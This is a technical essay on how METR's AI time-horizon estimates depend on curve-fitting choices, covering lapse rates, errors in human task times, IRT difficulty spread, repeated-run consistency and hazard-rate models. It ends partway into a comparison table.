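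In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The strongest systems still soon came close to the top of the range. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had too few tasks above 12 hours to show where the model's performance fell, so the fitted curve depended heavily on its results on shorter tasks.

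### Failures on very short tasks

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how much these estimates depend on the choice of statistical model. One problem was that AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them.

Barry took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the system's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, from 1 hour 10 minutes to a little over 2 hours. The slope, calculated from the ratio between the two horizons, rose from about 0.41 per doubling to about 0.65.

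A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks much shorter than the system's 50% horizon, so even a few failures there are very improbable if the curve is steep. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, the predicted chance of failing a one-minute task is about 1 in 300 with a slope of 0.6 and about 1 in 50 with a slope of 0.41. Each such failure is about six times as probable under the more gradual curve, and therefore lowers the fitted slope.

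The lower slope then changes the predictions for long tasks. Opus 4.6's two curves cross at about five and a half hours, where both predict roughly 61% success. Beyond that point, the gradual curve predicts more success, so it reaches 50% later. At 30 hours, the upper limit of the suite, it predicts 37% and the steeper curve 24%. Only many more tasks of that length could have shown which prediction was right. Barry found that changing the short-task failures substantially lowered the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the top of the range.

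This problem is well known in psychophysics. Listeners sometimes sneeze or press the wrong button when comparing two very different tones, and so give a wrong answer. Ignoring these lapses can flatten the fitted curve and shift the estimated threshold. Researchers therefore often add a lapse rate, which puts a ceiling on the curve, as in the four-parameter IRT model.

Barry tried a fixed ceiling of 99.5%, loosely based on research that found people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. It made little difference, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was still about 11 hours, possibly because the ceiling was too high. Even with this ceiling, a failure on a one-minute task is about three times as probable under a slope of 0.41 as under one of 0.6. Estimating the lapse rate from the data, as psychophysicists often do, would allow a lower ceiling if one fit the results better.

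Some of these failures may not be lapses in the psychophysical sense. A listener's sneeze has nothing to do with the tones, but an AI system may fail a particular short task every time because the task is hard for it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) statistically reanalyzes METR's data for 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and the task's length. A lapse rate can't fully describe failures that cluster on particular tasks, because those failures come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

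### Other ways to fit the curve

METR had already found one error that made every curve too gradual. Its fitting software included regularization, a penalty that grows with the square of the slope and pulls the slope towards zero. METR made the penalty negligible on March 3, 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

This error made 50% horizons too long for strong systems and too short for weak ones. A flattened curve still has to fit the results in the middle of the suite. Strong systems succeed on most of those tasks, so flattening moves the point where their curves cross 50% to longer tasks, while weak systems fail most of them, so their crossing point moves to shorter tasks. The penalty lowered 80% horizons for nearly all systems.

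Barry also tried about ten alternatives to METR's standard fit. Some replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly, so that failures on easy tasks are less surprising. Others minimized squared errors, which limits the influence of any single failure. Another used a Weibull curve, which treats failure as possible at any moment during a task. Several assumed no formula, such as a moving average of success rates. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's method, and many gave a longer 80% horizon.

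The simplest alternative gave every AI system the same slope. The table compares it with some of the other fits for Opus 4.6. Some horizons are approximate because they are calculated from percentage changes. The slopes are calculated from the ratio of the two horizons.

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope (METR's method) | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.41 |
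| Separate slope, no failures under 15 minutes | 9 h | just over 2 h | about 0.65 |
| Separate slope, ceiling of 99.5% | about 11 h | 1 h 17 min | 0.45 |
| Shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 0.58 |
| Separate slope, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.54 |
| Shared slope, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.58 |

Barry compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks for each system, fitting the curve to the remaining tasks, and predicting the system's success on the omitted family. The shared slope gave the best predictions on both measures of error. Barry had started with a milder version that pulled each system's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving as the pull strengthened towards the extreme case of a single slope for all systems.

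Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11. This is good evidence that METR's separate slopes contain more noise than useful information. It is weaker evidence that the true slopes are equal, because real differences could be too small to estimate with so few tasks.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the suite provides 80 independent results for each system, one per task family, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of task length from one second to 30 hours. For a system with a slope of 0.6 and a 50% point in the middle of that range, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.13, so an estimate anywhere between 0.35 and 0.85 would be unsurprising. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, the standard error would be about 0.20, because few results would come from tasks longer than 12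 hours. Chance alone could therefore easily produce Opus 4.6's estimated slope of 0.41 if its true slope were 0.58.

The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, if the fit leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The difference comes almost entirely from a few eight-hour machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the change mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The slope implied by the horizons hardly changes, at about 0.45 without the public tasks, because the 80% horizon falls as well.

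### Errors in human times

The human times are quite uncertain, though the analysis so far treats them as exact. People differ in speed, and some tasks have only one successful human attempt or none. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 use an expert's estimate instead of a valid human measurement.

Barry estimated the size of the errors from tasks that several people had completed, and from tasks with both an estimate and a measured time. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

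Errors like these flatten success curves, because tasks with the same recorded time differ in true length. The averaging formula from the first section gives a rough idea of the effect. A true slope of 0.6 would appear as about 0.55 if every human time came from one attempt, and as about 0.52 if every time were an estimate. Random errors in human times therefore matter, but they can't explain why the slope is nearer 0.6 than 2.

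Errors in the recorded times can also distort the top of the scale. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high, and a system that completes them gets too much credit. As a simple check, reducing all times above eight hours to eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10–15%.

Barry also tried to remove the effect of the errors with a method called simulation-extrapolation. It adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extends the trend backwards to estimate what the horizon would be with no error. With separate slopes, the adjustment lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, increasing the slope from 0.41 to 0.54. With a shared slope, both horizons fell by 6% and the slope stayed the same. After the adjustment, the separate-slope and shared-slope methods nearly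 agreed.

This agreement makes the shared slope more credible, but the adjustment is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

Errors in the human time estimates matter less if they multiply every task's time by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. If maintainers were ten times as fast on every task, using their times would make all horizons a tenth as long but leave the slopes unchanged, because each curve would only shift along the logarithmic time axis. The slopes would change only if the factor grew or shrank with task length.

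Failed human attempts may cause an error of that kind, because METR calculates human times from successful attempts only. In the original study, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of up to 30 seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at longer ones. A task that most people fail probably takes a typical professional longer than the few successful attempts took. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. If the correction is larger for long tasks than for short ones, it spreads the tasks over more doublings of length and makes the curves slightly more gradual.

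The growth of horizons over time is much less sensitive to these problems. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to those of the easier tasks, which could change both the doubling time and the slopes.

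### Whether newer systems have steeper curves

If newer systems were becoming more consistent, with fewer failures on tasks well within their ability, their curves should be getting steeper. The 80% horizon would then grow faster than the 50% horizon and gradually catch up with it.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every 207 and 204 days, respectively, between 2019 and early 2025. Over six years, this difference would narrow the gap between them by only about a sixth of a doubling, raising the success curve's slope from roughly 0.58 to 0.62. In 2026, METR still described the two trends as very similar, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

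However, parallel trends are a fairly insensitive test for changes in slope. If the slope had risen from 0.6 to 0.9 over those six years, the doubling time of the 80% horizon would have been about 193 days instead of 207. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of the 50% horizon ran from 166 to 240 days. The same tasks determine both trends, so their errors partly cancel in the comparison, but a moderate change in slope could still go unnoticed. A large change, such as a doubling of the slope every two years, would have been obvious.

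AI systems' slopes could also change in the opposite direction, falling towards the human slope. Judging by the numbers of successful attempts, people's success seems to fall very gradually as tasks get longer. It was 95% on the tasks of up to 30 seconds and 51% on the longer ones, a difference of about 2.85 units of log-odds. If a typical short task took 5 seconds and a typical longer one took an hour, the human slope would be about 0.3 per doubling, half the average slope of AI systems. This figure is rough, since different people attempted different tasks and the typical lengths are guesses.

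The apparent shift towards that human figure in Opus 4.6's slope of 0.41 could easily come from the method. The slope rises to about 0.65 when the failures on short tasks are removed, and the shared slope of 0.58 predicts unseen results better. For a system with a four-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve already predicts a 23% failure rate on one-minute tasks, so an extra 2% of lapses hardly affects the fit. For a system with a 12-hour horizon and the same slope, the predicted rate is about 0.3%, so the same lapses flatten the curve considerably. Newer systems could therefore appear to have more gradual curves even if their true slopes and lapse rates had stayed constant.

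Using human time as the scale also complicates comparisons between generations of AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Below and above that range, difficulty rises by a roughly constant amount each time human time doubles.

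A system's success rate is therefore nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and falls faster elsewhere. Systems from different generations reach 50% success at different points in this range or beyond it, so the steepness around that point can change between generations even if all systems respond to difficulty in the same way. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

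Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on families of tasks that they had left out of the fit. On all 12 measures, the curves predicted better than the straight-line fit with a shared slope. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where a straight line fits worst. Their two new models still give all systems the same slope, but they apply it to difficulty instead of to the number of doublings of human time. The result supports the view that different generations of systems respond to difficulty in the same way, and that difficulty rises unevenly with human time in the middle of the scale.

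Their analysis also helps explain why METR's chart has held up despite the uneven scale. When they rescaled their estimates of the systems' abilities, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's fit uses each system's results on every task, and the flat region covers only part of the range. The chart may therefore track general ability on the suite better than the length of task that a system completes half the time.

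### Longer tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

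*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original study found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

When a system's 50% horizon is 40 hours, uncertainty about the slope has large practical effects. The system's 80% horizon is about seven and a half hours if the shared slope of 0.58 still applies, but less than four hours if the slope is 0.41.

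Longer tasks should make the slope easier to measure, because they provide results at lengths beyond the strongest systems' 50% points. Failures on very short tasks would then have less influence on the upper part of the curve. But METR can't easily pay several professionals to spend weeks on each task, and longer tasks in the earlier suite already relied more on estimated times. If the new estimates are at least as uncertain as the old ones, they will make the curve look more gradual at the long end.

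The relation between task length and difficulty is roughly straight from 30 minutes to 30 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees it continues beyond that range. A month-long project might be much harder for an AI system than a week-long one, or it might consist of similar work that takes longer. In the second case, success would fall slowly as tasks got longer, and a small improvement in ability could raise a system's horizon from a week to a month.

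## How much of the shallow slope comes from differences between tasks

METR fits its curves as if all tasks that take humans the same time were equally hard for AI. If those tasks differ in difficulty, averaging over them flattens the curve, and success on any one kind of task falls more steeply with difficulty than a slope of 0.6 per doubling suggests. The size of the effect depends on the difficulty spread, which is how much AI difficulty varies among tasks with the same human time. In 2026, three studies estimated each task's difficulty from AI systems' results instead of assuming it from human time.

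### Typical and marginal horizons

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian version of the two-parameter IRT model to METR's results. Each AI system has one ability, and each task has its own discrimination and difficulty. The difficulty depends partly on human time:

difficulty = c + k × log(human time) + u

The constants c and k are the same for all tasks. The last term, u, is the part of a task's difficulty that human time doesn't explain, and Moss assumes it follows a normal distribution.

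Moss converts u into time to make it easier to interpret. One standard deviation of unexplained difficulty is equivalent to making a task about 4.7 times longer. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as an average 4.7-hour task, and one that is one standard deviation easier is as hard as an average 13-minute task. Two standard deviations correspond to a factor of about 22.

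With a spread this large, "the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time" can mean two things. The typical horizon is the length at which the system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task drawn at random from tasks of that length. The two are equal at 50%, because easier tasks raise the average success rate as much as harder ones lower it. At 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because an easier task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80.

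People who give an AI system a new task usually don't know whether the task is unusually hard for its length, so the marginal horizon is more useful to them than the typical horizon. Moss believed that METR reported something close to the typical horizon, and that its 80% figures therefore overstated what AI systems could do by about a factor of ten. The table shows the estimates for two systems.

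| 80% horizon | METR | Moss, typical | Moss, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 15 min | 21 min | 0.8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 min | about 110 min | 5 min |

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the results near one hour include both easy and hard one-hour tasks. It never calculates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so it couldn't produce a typical horizon. Barry agreed with Kwa.

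Kwa also expected METR's 80% horizon to be the shortest of the three, followed by the marginal and then the typical, but in Moss's results the marginal horizon is much shorter than METR's. Errors in the recorded human times and real differences in difficulty both flatten METR's fit. Correcting the errors should lengthen METR's horizon to give the marginal one, and also removing the differences in difficulty should lengthen it again to give the typical one.

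Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as typical, but still doubted that it was marginal, because calculating a marginal horizon requires averaging over the differences between tasks and METR's method has no such step. This doubt seems mistaken, because a model needs that step only if it has first separated out those differences. METR's fit never separates them, so it estimates the average success rate directly, provided that its curve has roughly the right shape.

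Assuming a logistic curve seems to make little difference to the 80% horizon, at least for one system. In the research note on METR's modelling choices, Barry fitted a local regression to Claude Opus 4.6's results. This method estimates success from tasks of similar length without assuming a logistic curve. Barry's figures for METR imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes with the local regression and 70 minutes with the logistic curve. If the true marginal horizon were ten times shorter than METR's, the local regression should have given a much shorter horizon.

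Moss's estimate of the spread is also too small to explain the gap between the typical and marginal horizons. The gap would be largest if success on each task were all-or-nothing. The marginal 80% horizon would then be 0.84 standard deviations below the typical one, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above that point. With a spread of 4.7, the gap would be a factor of 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it is a factor of 26.

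Something else in Moss's statistical model must account for the rest, most likely discrimination. If some tasks have very low discrimination, the model predicts frequent failures on them however short they are, which could pull the average below 80% even for one-minute tasks. As Barry pointed out in the same discussion, a model that lets discrimination vary between tasks has to average over that variation too. Estimates of discrimination are also unreliable when few systems have attempted each question, as the section on benchmark questions described. The 0.8-minute figure is therefore weak evidence about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do, but the estimated spread of 4.7 doesn't depend on it.

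### How much of the spread comes from errors in human times

Barry had another objection that does affect the spread. Moss used a single term for all unexplained difficulty, so a task with a wrong human time looks unusually hard or easy for AI. According to Barry, only about five of the 30 longest tasks had been timed with people at that point. Barry had built a similar Bayesian model that handled timed and estimated tasks separately and used only the timed ones to calculate horizons. Its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's. Moss accepted that errors in the estimated times could explain why the marginal horizons were so short.

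Barry's measurements of these errors allow a rough correction. In natural logarithms, Moss's spread has a standard deviation of 1.55, or a variance of 2.4. Barry put the standard deviation of the error at 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for an expert's estimate. If 29% of tasks have estimates, as in METR's current suite, and the rest have two successful human attempts on average, the errors contribute a variance of about 0.5, a little over a fifth of the total. Removing them reduces the spread from a factor of 4.7 to about 3.9.

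Even if every human time in the suite were an estimate, the corrected spread would still be about 3. Most of the spread therefore seems real, though the correction would be larger for the longest tasks, where estimates are most common.

A follow-up by Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, supports the same conclusion. Korenblit extended Moss's model to account for errors in human times and found that assuming larger errors in the estimates changed the results little. He also found that people's times on the same task sometimes differ far more than a log-normal distribution would predict. Some of the tasks that look extraordinarily hard or easy for AI may have very inaccurate human times.

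The formula for averaged curves gives the slope that individual tasks would need for METR's average slope to be about 0.6. The spread in this calculation includes errors in human times.

| Total spread (one standard deviation) | Slope of individual curves, per doubling | 90%-to-10% range of individual curves |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 7.3 doublings |
| factor of 3 | 0.75 | 5.9 doublings |
| factor of 4.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 doublings |
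| factor of 6 | 2.5 | 1.7 doublings |
| factor of 6.3 | nearly vertical | close to zero |

If the spread is 4.7, as Moss estimates, the individual curves are nearly twice as steep as the average curve. But this result is so sensitive to the spread that an estimate of 6 would more than double the individual slope again, and 6 is well within the range of error expected from a few hundred tasks with uncertain human times. The spread alone is evidence that differences between tasks account for a large part of the shallow slope, but it isn't enough to determine how steep the individual curves are.

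### A flexible curve from human time to difficulty

Moss and METR both assume that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty on average. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa noted that doing better on very hard tasks can even shorten a system's 80% horizon, because the logistic curve can't fit its two ends separately. Kwa recommended a more flexible curve that never rises as tasks get longer, but METR had too few tasks to fit such a curve for each system.

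Nguyen and Fithian got around this problem by fitting a single bend for all 26 systems. They started from Barry's shared-slope version of METR's method, in which

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the task's human time, α is the system's ability and β is the slope that all systems share. Their Model 1 replaces the straight line with a flexible curve f:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

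Nguyen and Fithian estimate the shape of f from the data, requiring that longer tasks not be easier on average. Because f is the same for every system, they can interpret it as a conversion from human time to AI difficulty.

Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty θ, which can differ from the average for its length:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

log-odds of success = α − βθ

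The family effect is shared by a group of related tasks, such as several versions of one debugging problem, while the task effect is specific to a single task. Both follow normal distributions whose spread can change with task length. Nguyen and Fithian average over both effects to find a system's chance of success at a given length, so their horizons are marginal.

To judge the models, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been held out once. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three ways, which gives 12 measures. Two of the scores test the predicted probabilities across the whole range, and the other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly.

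For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 points for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 points for each success on a longer task. At the length where the system succeeds in 80% of attempts, the expected penalty is 0.16 points whether or not the horizon includes that length, since a 20% chance of losing 0.8 points equals an 80% chance of losing 0.2. Setting the horizon too long or too short raises the expected penalty. Because the score counts every task, easy or hard, the marginal 80% horizon gives the lowest expected penalty.

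Both new models beat the shared-slope baseline on every measure, but the improvement for most individual systems was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling all 26 systems. Nguyen and Fithian did not score Moss's model, but scoring it with the same measure would directly test the 0.8-minute figure.

The nearly flat stretch of f, from 2 to 30 minutes, covers almost four doublings of human time. Tasks in this range still vary in difficulty, but for reasons that human time doesn't capture.

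Average difficulty hardly increases over the flat stretch, so a success curve that barely falls there doesn't mean that performance declines gradually as tasks get harder. The individual curves could still be steep.

### A straight line across five benchmarks

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They wanted to predict how long tasks take people without timing anyone. They fitted a single two-parameter IRT model to results from five sources: METR's original 170 tasks, software issues from SWE-bench Verified, machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench, office work from GDPval and security challenges from Cybench. About half of the entries in the combined table of systems and tasks were missing, but removing half of the remaining entries barely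 changed how the tasks ranked by difficulty (rank correlation 0.97).

Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulties without using human times, then compared them with METR's human times. A straight line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, with each unit of difficulty corresponding to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. They then used this line to predict human times on the other benchmarks. On Cybench, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time the first human team took to solve the challenge, but these predictions covered only challenges that at least one AI system had solved.

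They also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. If AI ability on the IRT scale rises steadily over time, and the logarithm of METR's horizons does too, then each must be a linear function of the other. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so it should also be linear in the logarithm of human time.

This argument is weaker than the empirical result. Ability need not rise steadily on an IRT scale, because stretching parts of the scale doesn't change the predictions. METR's method for estimating horizons also already assumes a straight line.

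A straight-line fit of 81% doesn't show whether average difficulty rises steadily or has a flat stretch. Suppose tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, and average difficulty rose steadily except for a complete pause between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line would still explain about 95% of the variation in average difficulty, and other differences between tasks would lower that figure. Nguyen and Fithian tested for a bend and found that including one improved predictions on held-out tasks, which is better evidence about the shape.

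But the pause matters for what *BRIDGE* tries to do. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, AI results can't show whether a new task is more like a 2-minute task or a 30-minute one. A prediction from the straight line could be off by a large factor in this range even if the line fits well overall.

The line leaves 19% of the variation unexplained, which gives another estimate of the difficulty spread. If the human times are spread evenly over the suite's range, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about two doublings, or a factor of roughly 4.3. That is close to Moss's 4.7, and both figures include errors in human times. The agreement suggests that the estimate isn't an artifact of Moss's model, but the two studies share most of their METR tasks, so it doesn't show that the same spread would appear in other work.

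### What repeated runs show about single tasks

All these estimates of the spread concern tasks that are unusually hard or easy for AI systems in general. A system can also have its own strengths and weaknesses, so it may reliably complete one task and reliably fail another that is equally hard for most systems. Repeated runs reflect both kinds of difference.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the logic. For a fixed AI system, every task has some true probability of success. If M is the number of tasks and N the number of runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

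(variance between tasks + average run-to-run variance / N) / M

The variance between tasks is the variance of their true success probabilities, and a task with success probability p has a run-to-run variance of p(1 − p). More runs per task reduce only the run-to-run part. If each task were either certain to succeed or certain to fail, that part would be zero, and repeating a run would add no information.

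METR's data are fairly close to that extreme. Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from the system and the task's length alone. The 60% is high because METR's suite ranges from one-second to 30-hour tasks, and many of them are trivially easy or far too hard for most systems.

These two percentages allow a rough estimate of the individual slopes. If tasks are spread evenly over a wide range of lengths and each has a logistic curve, the share of mixed results is inversely proportional to the slope of those curves, because steeper curves leave fewer tasks with an intermediate chance of success. The shared-slope fit has a slope of about 0.6 and predicts 40% mixed results, but the actual share is 17%. The individual curves should therefore be about 2.4 times as steep, with a slope of about 1.4 per doubling and a 90%-to-10% range of about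 three doublings.

This is somewhat steeper than the 1.1 that follows from Moss's spread, as expected, because unanimity also reflects the strengths and weaknesses of individual systems, which Moss's spread leaves out.

*BRIDGE* gives a third figure. It estimated a discrimination of 3.92 per unit of difficulty for METR's tasks, which converts to 3.3 per doubling of human time. But it first reduced each system's repeated runs of a METR task to a single result, counted as a success if at least half of the runs succeeded. With eight runs, this roughly doubles the slope around the 50% point, because a task with a 70% chance of success on each run almost always counts as a success. Correcting for this gives a slope of about 1.5.

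All three figures are approximate and come from overlapping data, but by all three, METR's average curve is at most about half as steep as the curves for individual tasks. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour will therefore usually complete a particular one-hour task nearly every time or fail it nearly every time, rather than have an even chance on it. The task's length alone isn't enough to predict whether the system will complete it or fail.

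Nguyen and Fithian built this clustering into Model 2. Each combination of system and task has its own probability of success, which varies around the value predicted from the system's ability and the task's difficulty. The model therefore gives less weight to extra runs of the same task, since they mostly repeat what the first runs showed.

Eight passes out of eight don't prove that a task is completely safe to delegate. A system with a 90% chance of success on each run gets that result 43% of the time, and the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. Some unanimous failures could also come from faulty tasks, such as one whose scoring program rejects every correct answer.

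Success can be much less consistent on other benchmarks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, ran four AI systems eight times on each of 25 tasks and counted how often each system fully completed them.

| System | Failed all 8 runs | Mixed results | Passed all 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Sol | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 |

Gemini completed 19 of the 25 tasks at least once, but none in all eight runs. On most tasks of this kind, it succeeds on some runs and fails on others.

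On the hard version of *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark based on scientific software, 28% of system-task pairs had mixed results across just three runs. The share again differed greatly between systems. Gemini had mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks, and Astra had them on 8.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency as the share of variance in results that comes from differences between questions. The share is 1 if the system always passes or always fails each question, and 0 if it has the same chance of passing all of them. Most systems attempted each question 64 times. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the share was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. On the two easier levels, it was 0.56 to 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.75 to 0.77 for GPT-5.

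None of these figures is directly comparable with METR's 83%. A benchmark with a narrower range of difficulty has fewer trivially easy and impossibly hard tasks, so it produces more mixed results even if the individual curves are equally steep. GPT-4o's share is low on GAIA's hardest level, but its accuracy there is only 7%, which leaves little room for its success rate to vary between questions.

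Comparing systems on the same tasks avoids part of this problem. In *Bank-World*, 14 of Opus's results and 13 of Sol's were unanimous, compared with six each for Gemini and Grok. This could mean that Opus and Sol have steeper individual curves, although 25 tasks are few and the systems' average success rates also differ. The three statistical models in this section could not detect such a difference because none of them gives each AI system its own slope. Moss's model and the one by Liu and colleagues let the slope vary between tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian's uses one slope for everything.

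## Whether the risk of failure is constant, rising or falling during a task

The statistical models so far predict the chance of success from a task's length but don't explain why longer tasks are harder. An eight-hour task is often a series of shorter ones, so it may be harder simply because it gives an AI system more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. If so, how steeply success falls would depend on how the risk of such a mistake changes during the task.

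### A constant risk

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version of this idea. An AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute that the task would take a person. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, the chance of fatal failure in the next stretch, given none so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, just as a radioactive sample decays:

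P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

Here t is the task's human time and h is the system's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon.

Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The argument also assumes that AI systems rarely recover from their mistakes.

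The half-life determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the half-life, or about a third of it, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

The half-life also determines the slope. If x is the number of doublings of task length, differentiating the formula gives

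dP/dx = −(ln 2)² × (t / h) × P

At the 50% point, t equals h and P is 0.5, so success falls at a rate of 0.24 per doubling of t. Dividing by P × (1 − P), which is 0.25, converts this into a log-odds slope of 0.96 per doubling. The curve isn't logistic, so the slope varies. It is about 0.7 on very short tasks and 1.8 where success has fallen to 10%. Success falls from 90% to 10% over about four and a half doublings.

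METR's average slope of about 0.6 is clearly shallower, and at that slope the same fall takes 7.3 doublings. Ord compared the two kinds of curve by eye and judged that they fit about equally well overall, but preferred the exponential because it has one parameter for each system instead of two.

People's success declined even more slowly. They completed about half of METR's tasks at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% at 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would give 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, apparently by halving success each time the length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, but also that pooling results from people of different abilities could flatten the curve.

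### A falling risk

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. The reason was an analysis from the previous month in which Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data:

P(success) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

The parameter s sets the timescale, and k sets how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k = 0.6, the rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed human time doubles.

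Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI system, which persuaded Ord. A better fit alone would not have, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord describes the estimates as clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. They changed little from older systems to newer ones, which had improved by lowering the risk at every stage of a task.

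The slope of a Weibull curve at its 50% point is 0.96 × k. A k of 0.6 therefore gives a slope of 0.58, which matches the shared slope that best predicted METR's results for AI systems. The human k of 0.37 gives a slope of 0.36, close to the rough figure of 0.3 for people. The Weibull fits therefore describe the same gradual curve in different terms, with the added claim that it is gradual because the risk of failure falls during a task.

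The choice of formula matters much more for very easy and very hard tasks than for those near the 50% point. The table compares the formulas for a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
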